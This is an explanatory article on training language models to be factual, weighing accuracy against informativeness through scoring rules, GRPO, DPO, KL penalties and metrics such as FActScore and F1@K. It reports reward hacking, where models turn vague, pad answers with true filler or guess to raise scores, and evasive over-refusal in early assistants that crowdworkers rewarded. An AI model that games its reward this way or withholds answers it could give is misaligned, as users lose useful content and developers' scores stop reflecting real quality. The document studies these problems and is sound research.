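# Rewarding informativeness as well as accuracy when training language models to be factual

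## What it means for an answer to be true and informative

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Some of what they write is false. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and developers can make them rarer with further training that rewards accurate answers and penalises wrong ones. But a model can get this reward without answering any better, by declining to answer, staying vague, saying very little, or stating safe but irrelevant facts. Some researchers therefore also reward informativeness, meaning how much correct and relevant content an answer gives.

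The table illustrates the difficulty with five replies a model might give to the question "Which Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win, and what for?", and it counts the claims in each. A claim is one checkable statement, which some researchers call an "atomic fact". It is supported if the evidence a checker consults confirms it.

| Reply | Supported claims / all claims | Factual precision | Does it answer the question? |
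|---|---|---|---|
| "She shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel for research on radiation, and won the 1911 chemistry prize alone for discovering polonium and radium." | 8 / 8 | 100% | Yes |
| "She shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie and Ernest Rutherford for research on radiation, and won the 1911 chemistry prize alone for discovering polonium and uranium." | 6 / 8 | 75% | Mostly |
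| "She won them for her work in science." | 1 / 1 | 100% | Barely |
| "I don't know." | 0 / 0 | undefined | No |
| "She grew up in Warsaw, studied in Paris and had two daughters." | 3 / 3 | 100% | No |

Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims in the answer. The vague reply and the facts about Curie's life score as high as the first reply on this measure, and higher than the second, even though the second names both prizes and most of the reasons for them. The biographical facts are filler claims, meaning that they are true but don't answer the question. The second reply is hard to judge because a reader learns more about the prizes from it than from the three below it combined, but can't tell that Rutherford and uranium are the mistakes.

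"I don't know" is an abstention, and whether it is a good reply depends on what the model could have said instead. If the model's best attempt would have included Rutherford and uranium, abstaining is reasonable. If it could have written the first reply, abstaining is evasive caution, which means withholding content the model could have given correctly, or making it vague.

A vague answer is not by itself evidence of evasion. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) give the example of asking where Barack Obama was born. "The United States", "Honolulu" and the name of the hospital are all correct answers, and a model may reply with the country even if it can produce the hospital's name. They suggest that this can happen simply because Obama and the United States occur together far more often in the training text than Obama and the hospital do, and not because the model is being cautious.

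### Truth and information as separate scores

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built a test of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that people and models trained on their writing may answer falsely because of popular misconceptions. They called an answer truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. Refusals, expressions of doubt and true but irrelevant remarks therefore count as truthful, and a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score. Lin and colleagues accepted this consequence and added a second score for informativeness, which measures whether the answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. They loosely compared truthfulness to precision, the share of what one says that is right, and informativeness to recall, the share of what there was to say that one included.

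Human evaluators picked a descriptive label for each answer, and each label had a fixed score between 0 and 1. "I have no comment", in reply to the mirror question, got 1.0 for truth and 0.1 for information. "Voodoo dolls have many uses" got 0.2 for information because it is vague. Saying that the Bermuda Triangle is in the Atlantic Ocean, when asked what happens to ships there, also got 0.2 for information. Hedging a false claim raised its truth score slightly. A flat falsehood scored 0.0 for truth, while "I'm not sure of the exact percentage, but I think it's around 10%", in reply to a question about how much of the brain people use, scored 0.2 for truth and 0.7 for information.

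Lin and colleagues penalised abstention only where an answer existed. A model that replied "I have no comment" when asked who won the 2032 presidential election received full marks for information, since nobody writing in 2021 could have said more. The researchers did not try to establish whether a model in some sense knew an answer it did not give, which they thought hard to decide with the methods of the time, so their scores cannot distinguish a model that withheld an answer from one that had none.

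Raters for *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) received similar instructions, under which neither "I don't know" nor an entirely off-topic reply is informative. Human rating is slow, and Lin and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to score answers automatically. They noted that these models had a strong bias towards labelling longer answers as informative.

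### Assistants that learned to evade

The best-known early case of evasive assistants came from training models to be harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models on crowdworkers' choices between two replies. At an early stage, many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They reasoned that "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and is easier to learn than being helpful. The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two replies to hostile prompts, which gave the models examples of what to avoid but none of a thoughtful response. Training on a larger share of prompts that called for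 help partly solved the problem.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that it could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation once a user had raised something objectionable. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness, which they identified as the cause. They noted that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. Their aim was to train an assistant that would engage with harmful requests and explain why it would not help.

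A model is being factually cautious when it withholds an answer or makes it vaguer because the answer might be wrong. This can happen even on harmless questions, like the one about Marie Curie. It differs from refusing a harmful request, where the model withholds an answer because it could do damage, even if it is correct.

Researchers have since raised this concern about factual training as well as harm. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), for example, adds terms for detail and relevance to a reward that would otherwise favour saying little.

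### How a checker scores a long answer

A TruthfulQA question calls for a one-sentence answer, but a biography runs to several paragraphs and makes dozens of statements, some of which may be true and others false, so a single verdict of "true" or "false" on the whole text is of little use. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a measure of factual precision for such text, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes as a two-step procedure. First, a language model extracts the claims, each a short statement with one piece of information. Then a model checks whether a reference source supports each claim. The score is the fraction of claims that are supported.

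This assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap, and that every claim has equal weight. The third assumption explains much of the result in the Curie table. The checker gives "had two daughters" the same credit as "discovered polonium", and the calculation doesn't take the question into account. Claims are also checked only against the source, so a true claim that the source omits counts against the answer.

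*FActScore* warns that a model which abstends often, or produces text with fewer facts, may score higher without deserving to. The formula averages only over the prompts the model responds to, so abstaining does not lower the score. (A test that gives abstention no more credit than a wrong answer encourages guessing instead.) Chen and colleagues give an extreme example of this weakness, an imaginary model that recites one Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Its factual precision would be very high, and so would its detail level, the number of supported claims in the answer.

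Newer checkers search the web for evidence instead of consulting one fixed source, which made them slow. VeriScore, the checker that Chen and colleagues used, originally took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by extracting and verifying many claims in parallel. Speed matters because some kinds of training require scoring every new answer the model writes.

### How training uses the score

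A model that chooses its words with some randomness will usually give ten different answers when asked the same question ten times. Developers can use this variation in several ways.

The simplest method is fine-tuning on chosen answers. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training prompt, ran the checker on all of them, and kept only the one with the highest factual precision. They then adjusted the model's parameters to make that answer more likely.

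Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, also learns from a worse answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a replacement for a more cumbersome procedure, in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then train the language model against those predictions. DPO needs only pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and p₀ for the probability that the starting model gave it. For each pair, training increases the quantity

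β × [ log( p(preferred) / p₀(preferred) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ]

where β is a constant that governs how far the model may move from its starting point. The preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update.

The result then depends on how the developers choose the pairs. Chen and colleagues chose the two answers from their ten samples with the widest gap in factual precision, but required their lengths to be within about 10% of each other. More factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out the false statements, so without this restriction DPO can teach the model to write much less.

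DPO in this form trains on a fixed set of answer pairs that the starting model wrote. As training changes the model, those answers resemble its current output less and less. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new answers throughout training. Most of the recent factuality work uses a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (64 in that work) and a scorer assigns each one a reward. The algorithm calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, with a limit on how much one update can gain from changing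 any word's probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others for the same prompt.

Suppose a group consists of the four Curie replies that contain claims, and the reward is factual precision alone. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 1 and 1, which average about 0.94. The detailed reply with two errors gets an advantage of −1.73, and each of the others gets +0.58. Training therefore encourages the vague reply and the reply about Warsaw and the daughters just as much as the full, correct answer. If training on such a reward teaches a model to be vague, that is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without the behaviour the developers wanted.

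Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the model close to the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's current output probabilities and those of the starting model, multiplied by a coefficient. The divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they are identical. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, so its scores may be meaningless if the model being trained drifts too far. Without the penalty, the model may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward with a coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that it might be unnecessary at that value, while *DeepSeekMath* included it in the training loss with a coefficient of 0.04. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still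 describes reinforcement learning for factuality as maximising a reward while staying close to a reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result that can be used to calculate how well the penalty protects against vagueness. At the optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), where β is here the coefficient of the penalty. Suppose a model asked about Marie Curie starts by giving the correct detailed reply 40% of the time, the flawed detailed reply 40% and the vague reply 20%. Let the reward be factual precision and β be 0.1. The flawed reply earns 0.25 less than the others, so its probability relative to each of them falls by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. The model then gives the correct detailed reply roughly 63% of the time, the flawed one 5% and the vague one 32%. The penalty has kept the correct and vague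 replies in their original ratio of two to one, but the vague reply has still become more common because it gains part of the probability that the flawed reply lost. On a harder question, where the model starts at 10% correct detail, 70% flawed detail and 20% vagueness, the same calculation makes the vague reply the most common, at 56%.

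## Theory: what each scoring rule pays a model to say

In the Curie calculations, every reply had a known reward. When a model is unsure of an answer, its reply may turn out right or wrong, so we use the expected reward instead. This is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. The scoring rule and the probabilities determine which reply has the highest expected reward, and training on the rule pushes the model towards that reply.

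### Short answers

Take a question with one correct answer. A correct reply scores +1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong reply scores −k, where k is a penalty that the developers choose. A reward that scores these cases differently is a three-way reward. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p(1 + k) − k

Abstaining scores 0 for certain, so answering is better only if p(1 + k) is greater than k, which means

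p > k / (1 + k)

In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this value Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of certainty.

| Chance that the answer is right | k = 0 (threshold 0%) | k = 1 (threshold 50%) | k = 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | −1.00 |
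| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so it will be wrong almost half the time on the hardest questions it attempts. With a penalty of 9, it should withhold an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, which may be sensible for a drug dose but would be irritating for trivia questions.

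Developers can get the same threshold without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than t. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know", since 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.

The same reply is best under both versions, but their scales differ. The gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 4 points in the first and 1 point in the second, which matters when a KL penalty of fixed size works against the reward. The training algorithm can also change the effective penalty for a wrong answer. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group. Che and colleagues point out that when all but one of the replies in a group are abstentions, the one answer has an advantage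 of −√(G − 1) if it is wrong and +√(G − 1) if it is correct, where G is the group size. With 64 replies, that is about 7.9 in either direction, whatever value of k the developers chose. The model then learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if k was 9.

All of this assumes the model can tell how likely it is to be right. Suppose the penalty k is 9 and a model would be right 95% of the time on half the questions and 25% of the time on the other half. If it can tell which half a question belongs to, it should answer the first half and abstain on the second, for an average score of 0.25 per question. If it cannot, each answer has a 60% chance of being right and an expected score of −3. A high penalty can therefore make abstaining on everything the highest-scoring behaviour for a model that cannot tell which of its answers are likely to be right, even if it would have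 answered most of the questions correctly.

### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models effectively use k = 0, and that this is a large part of why models still guess. They compare the models to students in an exam that deducts no marks for wrong answers. A model that picks a stranger's birthday at random will be right about one time in 365, so its expected score is about 0.003, which is more than the zero it would get for saying it doesn't know.

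They prove that when a grader scores every reply either 1 or 0, and always scores an abstention 0, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about which answers the grader will accept. In each case the model considers possible, some answer scores 1, so at least one answer has an expected score above zero, while an abstention's expected score is zero. The result also holds for a model that can search the web, since it may still have to guess when the search fails.

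Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science questions, mathematics and software repair. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies from 1 to 10, and they thought its instructions might still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of how grading affects rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

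A benchmark is not a training reward, however, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose training data, model designs and algorithms partly by their effect on benchmark scores, so a technique that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy looks worse. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The SimpleQA comparison shows that an accuracy ranking can favour the model that guesses, but it does not show that a developer made a model guess more to improve its ranking.

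Kalai and colleagues also explain why models have so much to guess about. During pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, it learns patterns such as spelling very well, but birthdays follow no pattern. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if a model's probabilities match its training text, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

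Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to anything else. It never makes an error, but it is no help with questions beyond those two sources. They cite theoretical work on the same trade-off by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas. This work shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

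### Stating the penalty in the question

Putting a penalty for errors into a test is an old idea, and some school and university entrance exams have used one. What Kalai and colleagues add is that the question itself should state the penalty. An instruction might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake costs 9 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns nothing. For a threshold t the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is the earlier formula turned round. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3, the value used in 2026.)

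Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the penalty in the question because the right penalty varies with the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often will do well under some penalties and a model that rarely abstains will do well under others, so neither is clearly better in general. Stating the penalty lets a single model do well at every setting by changing how readily it abstains, which they call behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it by comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers at different penalties, without asking the model to report a probability.

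In 2026, researchers tested the effect of stating the scoring rubric in the question, using the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without the rubric, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rubric, it raised every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 0, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

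Without the method, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough, and a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues accept that "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" do not cover everything a model can say. A model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. In their framework, a biography with one false date is simply an error, though they note that counting the mistakes would be natural.

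### Long answers

Suppose a model could make six claims about a person, with chances of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 of being true. It starts with the safest and has to decide where to stop. Let T be the number of claims it makes and F the number that turn out to be supported, and assume the checker confirms every true claim and no false one. With the first four claims, the expected value of F is 0.99 + 0.95 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 3.64, so expected factual precision is 3.64/4 = 0.91.

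The table compares precision with three other rules. One is a smoothed form of precision that divides by T + 1 instead of T, which Chen and colleagues used as one term of their reward. Another adds 1 for each true claim and subtracts 1 for each false one. The third, an all-or-nothing reward, gives 1 if the answer contains no error and 0 otherwise. Bold marks the highest value in each column.

| Claims made | Chance that the last one is true | Precision, F/T | Smoothed, F/(T + 1) | +1 true, −1 false | All-or-nothing |
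|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | **0.990** | 0.495 | 0.98 | **0.990** |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.970 | 0.647 | 1.88 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.710 | 2.68 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.910 | **0.728** | 3.28 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.848 | 0.707 | **3.48** | 0.406 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.773 | 0.663 | 3.28 | 0.163 |

Under plain precision, a new claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be true than the average of the claims already in the answer. If a model begins with its safest claim, no remaining claim can meet that condition, so the model should stop after one.

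Smoothing has the same effect as adding one false claim to every answer. A single true claim scores 1/2, which gives the model a reason to add more. Another claim raises the expected score if its probability of being true is higher than the current score. The fourth claim therefore raises the score, since 0.8 is more than 0.710, but the fifth lowers it, since 0.6 is less than 0.728. This threshold rises as the answer gets longer. A model with twenty claims that are each 99% certain already has an expected score of 0.943, so adding a claim that is 90% certain would lower it. The smoothed form therefore discourages one-line answers but gives a model little reason to continue after several safe paragraphs.

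Under the sum, each claim is scored separately, so the threshold for short answers applies to each one. With a penalty of 1, the model should include the five claims that are more likely true than false. With a penalty of 9, it would include only two or three, because the 90% claim exactly breaks even. With no penalty, it would include all six.

The all-or-nothing column multiplies the chances together, which assumes that errors occur independently. They may not. A model that has confused two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once, and then the chance of a flawless answer falls more slowly as claims are added. It can never rise, though, since another claim is only another opportunity for error. The best answer under this rule has one claim, or none if the checker passes an empty answer, because a reply with no claims has no errors and earns 1 for certain. (The other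 three columns do not depend on independence, because the expected number of true claims is the same whether or not errors cluster.)

No stopping point is right for every reader. Going from four claims to five adds a claim with a 60% chance of being true. Someone drafting questions for a later search might want that fifth claim, but someone copying the answer into an obituary would not.

The rules also differ in how they score filler. Suppose the model knows ten more facts that are 99% certain but irrelevant to the question. If it adds them to all six claims, precision rises from 0.773 to 0.909, although the six claims are no more accurate. Under the sum, the ten facts add 9.8 points, more than the 3.48 points that the best selection of relevant claims would earn. Under the smoothed form, the filler also displaces relevant claims. Once the answer includes the ten facts and the safest relevant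 claim, its score is 0.908, so the 95% claim still helps but the 90% and 80% claims no longer do. The model therefore keeps only two of the four relevant claims it would have made without the filler.

An all-or-nothing reward discourages padding, because extra facts earn no credit and each one slightly lowers the chance of a flawless answer. However, it gives the same expected score to a relevant claim and an irrelevant one that is equally likely to be correct. Distinguishing them requires a reward that depends on the question, and none of these four formulas does.

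### Vague answers

A model can also make an answer safer without shortening it, by being less specific. In the earlier example of Barack Obama's birthplace, if the hospital is right then so is the city, and if the city is right then so is the country, so the country is always at least as likely to be correct as the other two. A rule that gives equal credit to any correct answer never favours a more specific one, whatever the penalty for errors, and it favours the country whenever the model is even slightly less sure of the city.

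A grader that accepts only the most specific answer creates the opposite problem. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If only the exact day gets credit, the vaguer and more honest answer scores zero, so the model has a higher expected score if it guesses a day, even when the guess is likely to be wrong.

A compromise is to give partial credit according to how specific the answer is. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, trained models with a reward of 1/√j for a correct answer at level j, where level 1 is the most specific, along with 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The hospital then earns 1 if correct, the city 0.71 and the country 0.58. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

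p × (1/√j) − (1 − p) = p(1 + 1/√j) − 1

If the model is 99% sure of the country, answering "the United States" has an expected reward of 0.99 × 1.577 − 1, or about 0.56. Naming the city has an expected reward of p × 1.707 − 1, where p is the probability that the city is correct, so the model must be at least 91% sure of the city for that answer to do better. A model that is 85% sure of the city will answer "the United States", even though the reward is higher for a correct answer with more detail. Naming the hospital does better than naming the country if the model is at least 78% sure of the hospital, because that answer gets the full point if correct.

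Much of this caution comes from the penalty for errors rather than the credit for detail. With no penalty, naming the city would score better on average once the model was about 81% certain of it, but with a penalty of 9 the model would have to be almost 98% certain. Raising the penalty is the natural way to discourage guessing on short questions, but it also makes a vague answer more attractive when one is available. Developers who raise the penalty would also have to widen the gap in credit between the levels to offset this.

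Another possibility is to score each level as a separate claim, with +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. If the model is 99% sure of the country, 85% sure of the city and 50% sure of the hospital, naming the country earns 0.98 on average, the city adds 0.70 and the hospital adds nothing. The model should name both the city and the country, since a mistake about the city would not lose it the credit for the country. In the earlier version, a wrong city made the whole reply an error, and the model could avoid that risk only by naming the country alone.

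Kalai and colleagues' idea of behavioural calibration suggests a third approach, in which the model gives the most useful answer that meets a confidence threshold t. With the same probabilities, the model would name the city at a threshold of 80% and the country at 90%. Someone still has to decide which answer is most useful. This is easy for places but much harder for, say, two explanations of a war.

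### What the KL penalty preserves

The analysis so far assumes that the model gives whichever reply has the highest expected reward. In practice, training usually includes a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model, so the model can keep giving some informative replies even when the reward doesn't favor them.

Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives reply y, p(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, state the usual objective, which is to maximise

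expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where the divergence is the sum over all replies of p(y) × log(p(y)/p₀(y)), and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best set of probabilities, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability ε from reply b to reply a. The expected reward rises by ε × (r(a) − r(b)). The penalty rises by ε × β × [log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b))]. At the optimum no such move can improve the total, so the two changes must be equal, which gives

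p(a)/p(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

This holds for every pair of replies, so p(y) must be proportional to p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). The earlier Curie example used this result. The optimum is unique because the divergence is a convex function of the probabilities.

If two replies receive the same reward, the exponential equals 1, which is why the correct and vague replies about Curie kept their original ratio. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 70% of the time and abstains 10% of the time. The table shows the optimum for three rewards with β = 0.5. This value makes the reward weak relative to the penalty, so the changes are easy to see.

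| Reward for correct / abstaining / wrong | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 65% | 4% | 31% |
| 1 / 1 / 0 | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 88% | 6% | 6% |

Under the second reward, the ratio of correct answers to abstentions likewise stays at two to one. If β falls to 0.1, wrong answers almost disappear, leaving 67% correct answers and 33% abstentions. Chen, Asai and colleagues, who used an all-or-nothing reward of this kind, similarly argue that the easiest way for a model to get the reward with minimal change is to keep its correct answers when it is confident and express uncertainty otherwise.

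The result in the last row is even better. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts that the three-way reward would make the model correct more than 99.9% of the time on a question it originally got right one time in five. This is far too optimistic as a forecast for new questions, because the formula treats each prompt separately and assumes the model can adjust the probability of every reply to that prompt as if it had seen the reward for each. The model can gradually learn the answer to a training question from the rewards. It gets no reward to learn from on a new question, so it can carry over only general habits, such as when to abstain.

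Suppose instead that the model cannot distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, so it can only choose whether to answer or abstain. It starts by answering 90% of the time, and an answer is correct with probability 20/90, or 22%. If correct answers and abstentions both receive a reward of 1, answering has an expected reward of 0.22 and abstaining has a reward of 1. The same formula with β = 0.1 now gives odds of answering of 9 × e^(−7.78), so the model answers 0.4% of the time. In the earlier case, two thirds of the replies were correct under the same reward, penalty and starting model, because the model could recognise the right answer.

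Under this reward, answering never has a higher expected value than abstaining, because even an answer that is 99% likely to be right earns less on average than the guaranteed 1 for abstaining. The reward corresponds to giving full credit for "I don't know", or an infinite penalty for errors. Only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. If a model is 90% likely to be right and initially answers 90% of the time, it would still answer 77% of the time at β = 0.1, but almost never at β = 0.01.

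The penalty has a milder effect when the reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. Che and colleagues derive the two-option case, in which the log odds of answering equal their starting value plus m/β. Here m = p(1 + k) − k is the expected gain from answering, and p is the model's chance of being right. If each prompt could be adjusted separately, the model would favor the better option except when p was in a narrow band around the threshold, and the band would shrink as β fell. With k = 1, the threshold is 50%. From the same nine-to-one start, the model would still answer more often than not down to a p of about 39% at β = 0.1, and about 49% at β = 0.01.

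A real model cannot adjust its response to each prompt separately, because every prompt uses the same parameters. An update that makes it less willing to answer one hard question may also make it less willing to answer an easy one. Che and colleagues prove, for a simplified mathematical model of this sharing, that when answering everything loses points on average, training can drift towards refusing almost everything, including questions where answering would gain points.

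## How informativeness is measured

The calculations in the last section started from known probabilities. Researchers who test a real model have only its answers, so they must measure informativeness from those. Most of the measures they use appeared between 2021 and 2024, and researchers often modify them slightly, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

TruthfulQA, from 2021, has a separate score for informativeness. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used its questions when they re-ran five published training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, but they dropped that score. They had a language model grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then took the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy over all questions and its accuracy over the questions it attempted. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the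 lower value. A model that attempts 10 questions out of 100 and gets 9 right has accuracies of 9% and 90%, and a harmonic mean of 16%.

### Factual precision

For long answers, many studies still use factual precision, F/T, averaged, as in *FActScore*, over only the prompts a model responds to. For example, *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether a model can meet a precision level the user requests, such as 80%.

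Leaving abstentions out of the score can change a comparison considerably. In the original tests on biographies, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined 0.5% and scored 42.5%. Counting each abstention as zero would have lowered the scores to 50.0% and 42.3% and roughly halved the gap. Precision also doesn't account for length. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about the same, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37. *FActScore* therefore recommends reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

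Those two numbers still don't show what an answer left out. *FActScore* gives the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate. The biography explains how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen.

The original human evaluation offered some protection against filler. Annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant, and the published figures add up only if irrelevant claims counted against the answer. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of claims were supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, and 50.0/(50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3) gives the reported score of 58.3%. The automated version checks only whether the source supports each claim.

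Researchers also have to decide how to score an answer that contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave such answers a precision of zero. One of their trained models often replied with a single word, and its precision on one set of prompts was 0.101. Excluding answers without claims, it would have been 0.781.

### Adding recall

Nobody has a complete list of the true and relevant things one could say about a person, so recall needs a substitute for that list. SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 along with a set of questions called LongFact, uses a number, K. An answer with at least K supported claims has perfect recall. The resulting measure, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

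P = F/T, R = min(F/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0, so "I don't know" does no better than an answer that is entirely false.

As long as F is no greater than K, F1@K simplifies to 2F/(T + K), which is twice the smoothed precision from the last section with K in place of 1. Another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than F/(T + K), or half the current score. This encourages guessing. For example, an answer that scores 0.8 can gain from a claim that is only 41% likely to be true. If K is 6, the model with six possible claims in the last section should make all of them. The last claim is more likely false than true, but adding it raises the expected score from 0.771 to 0.773. Once F reaches K, recall stops rising, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer.

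*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adopted the formula for its own checker and set K for each kind of prompt to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested. *Only Say What You Know* uses the same measure with GPT-5 as the checker, but sets K to the median number of supported claims. The number of claims and the number of supported claims can differ widely. The untrained model in Amatya and colleagues' tests averaged 27.6 claims per biography, of which 12.0 were supported. One of the methods they re-ran used a fixed K of 100.

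A median also depends on which models are in the comparison. When Amatya and colleagues rescored the same answers using different groups of models to set K, K ranged from 5 to 29 for biographies, and the untrained model's score ranged from 0.442 down to 0.331. The lowest K came from a group with five versions of a model that answered in a few words. In another case, adding one model to the group raised K from 20 to 23, and one method's improvement over the untrained model was no longer statistically significant.

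Chen and colleagues, at Meta, object that K is "semi-arbitrary" and doesn't reflect how many claims an ideal answer would contain. They add that it can produce a recall above 1. That is true of F/K, but the formula in *VERISCORE* caps recall at 1. With this cap and K = 20, however, an answer with 20 supported claims has the same recall as one with 60. Their first objection is stronger, because K is the same for every biography, regardless of how much there is to say about the person.

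Recall can be measured exactly if a question has a known list of answers. Cohen and colleagues use questions of this kind, such as which awards Barack Obama has received, and measure what share of the list a model gives.

### Counting claims

Chen and colleagues avoid K by reporting F, the detail level, alongside precision. F can rise even as a model makes more errors, because false claims don't reduce it. The researchers compared QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with Qwen2.5-32B, its counterpart without this reasoning. QwQ-32B made more supported claims per answer (27.3, compared with 21.9), but its precision was lower (38.3%, compared with 51.4%).

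Filler also raises F. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Precision and F were both high, although the reader learned nothing about Wildes except his profession.

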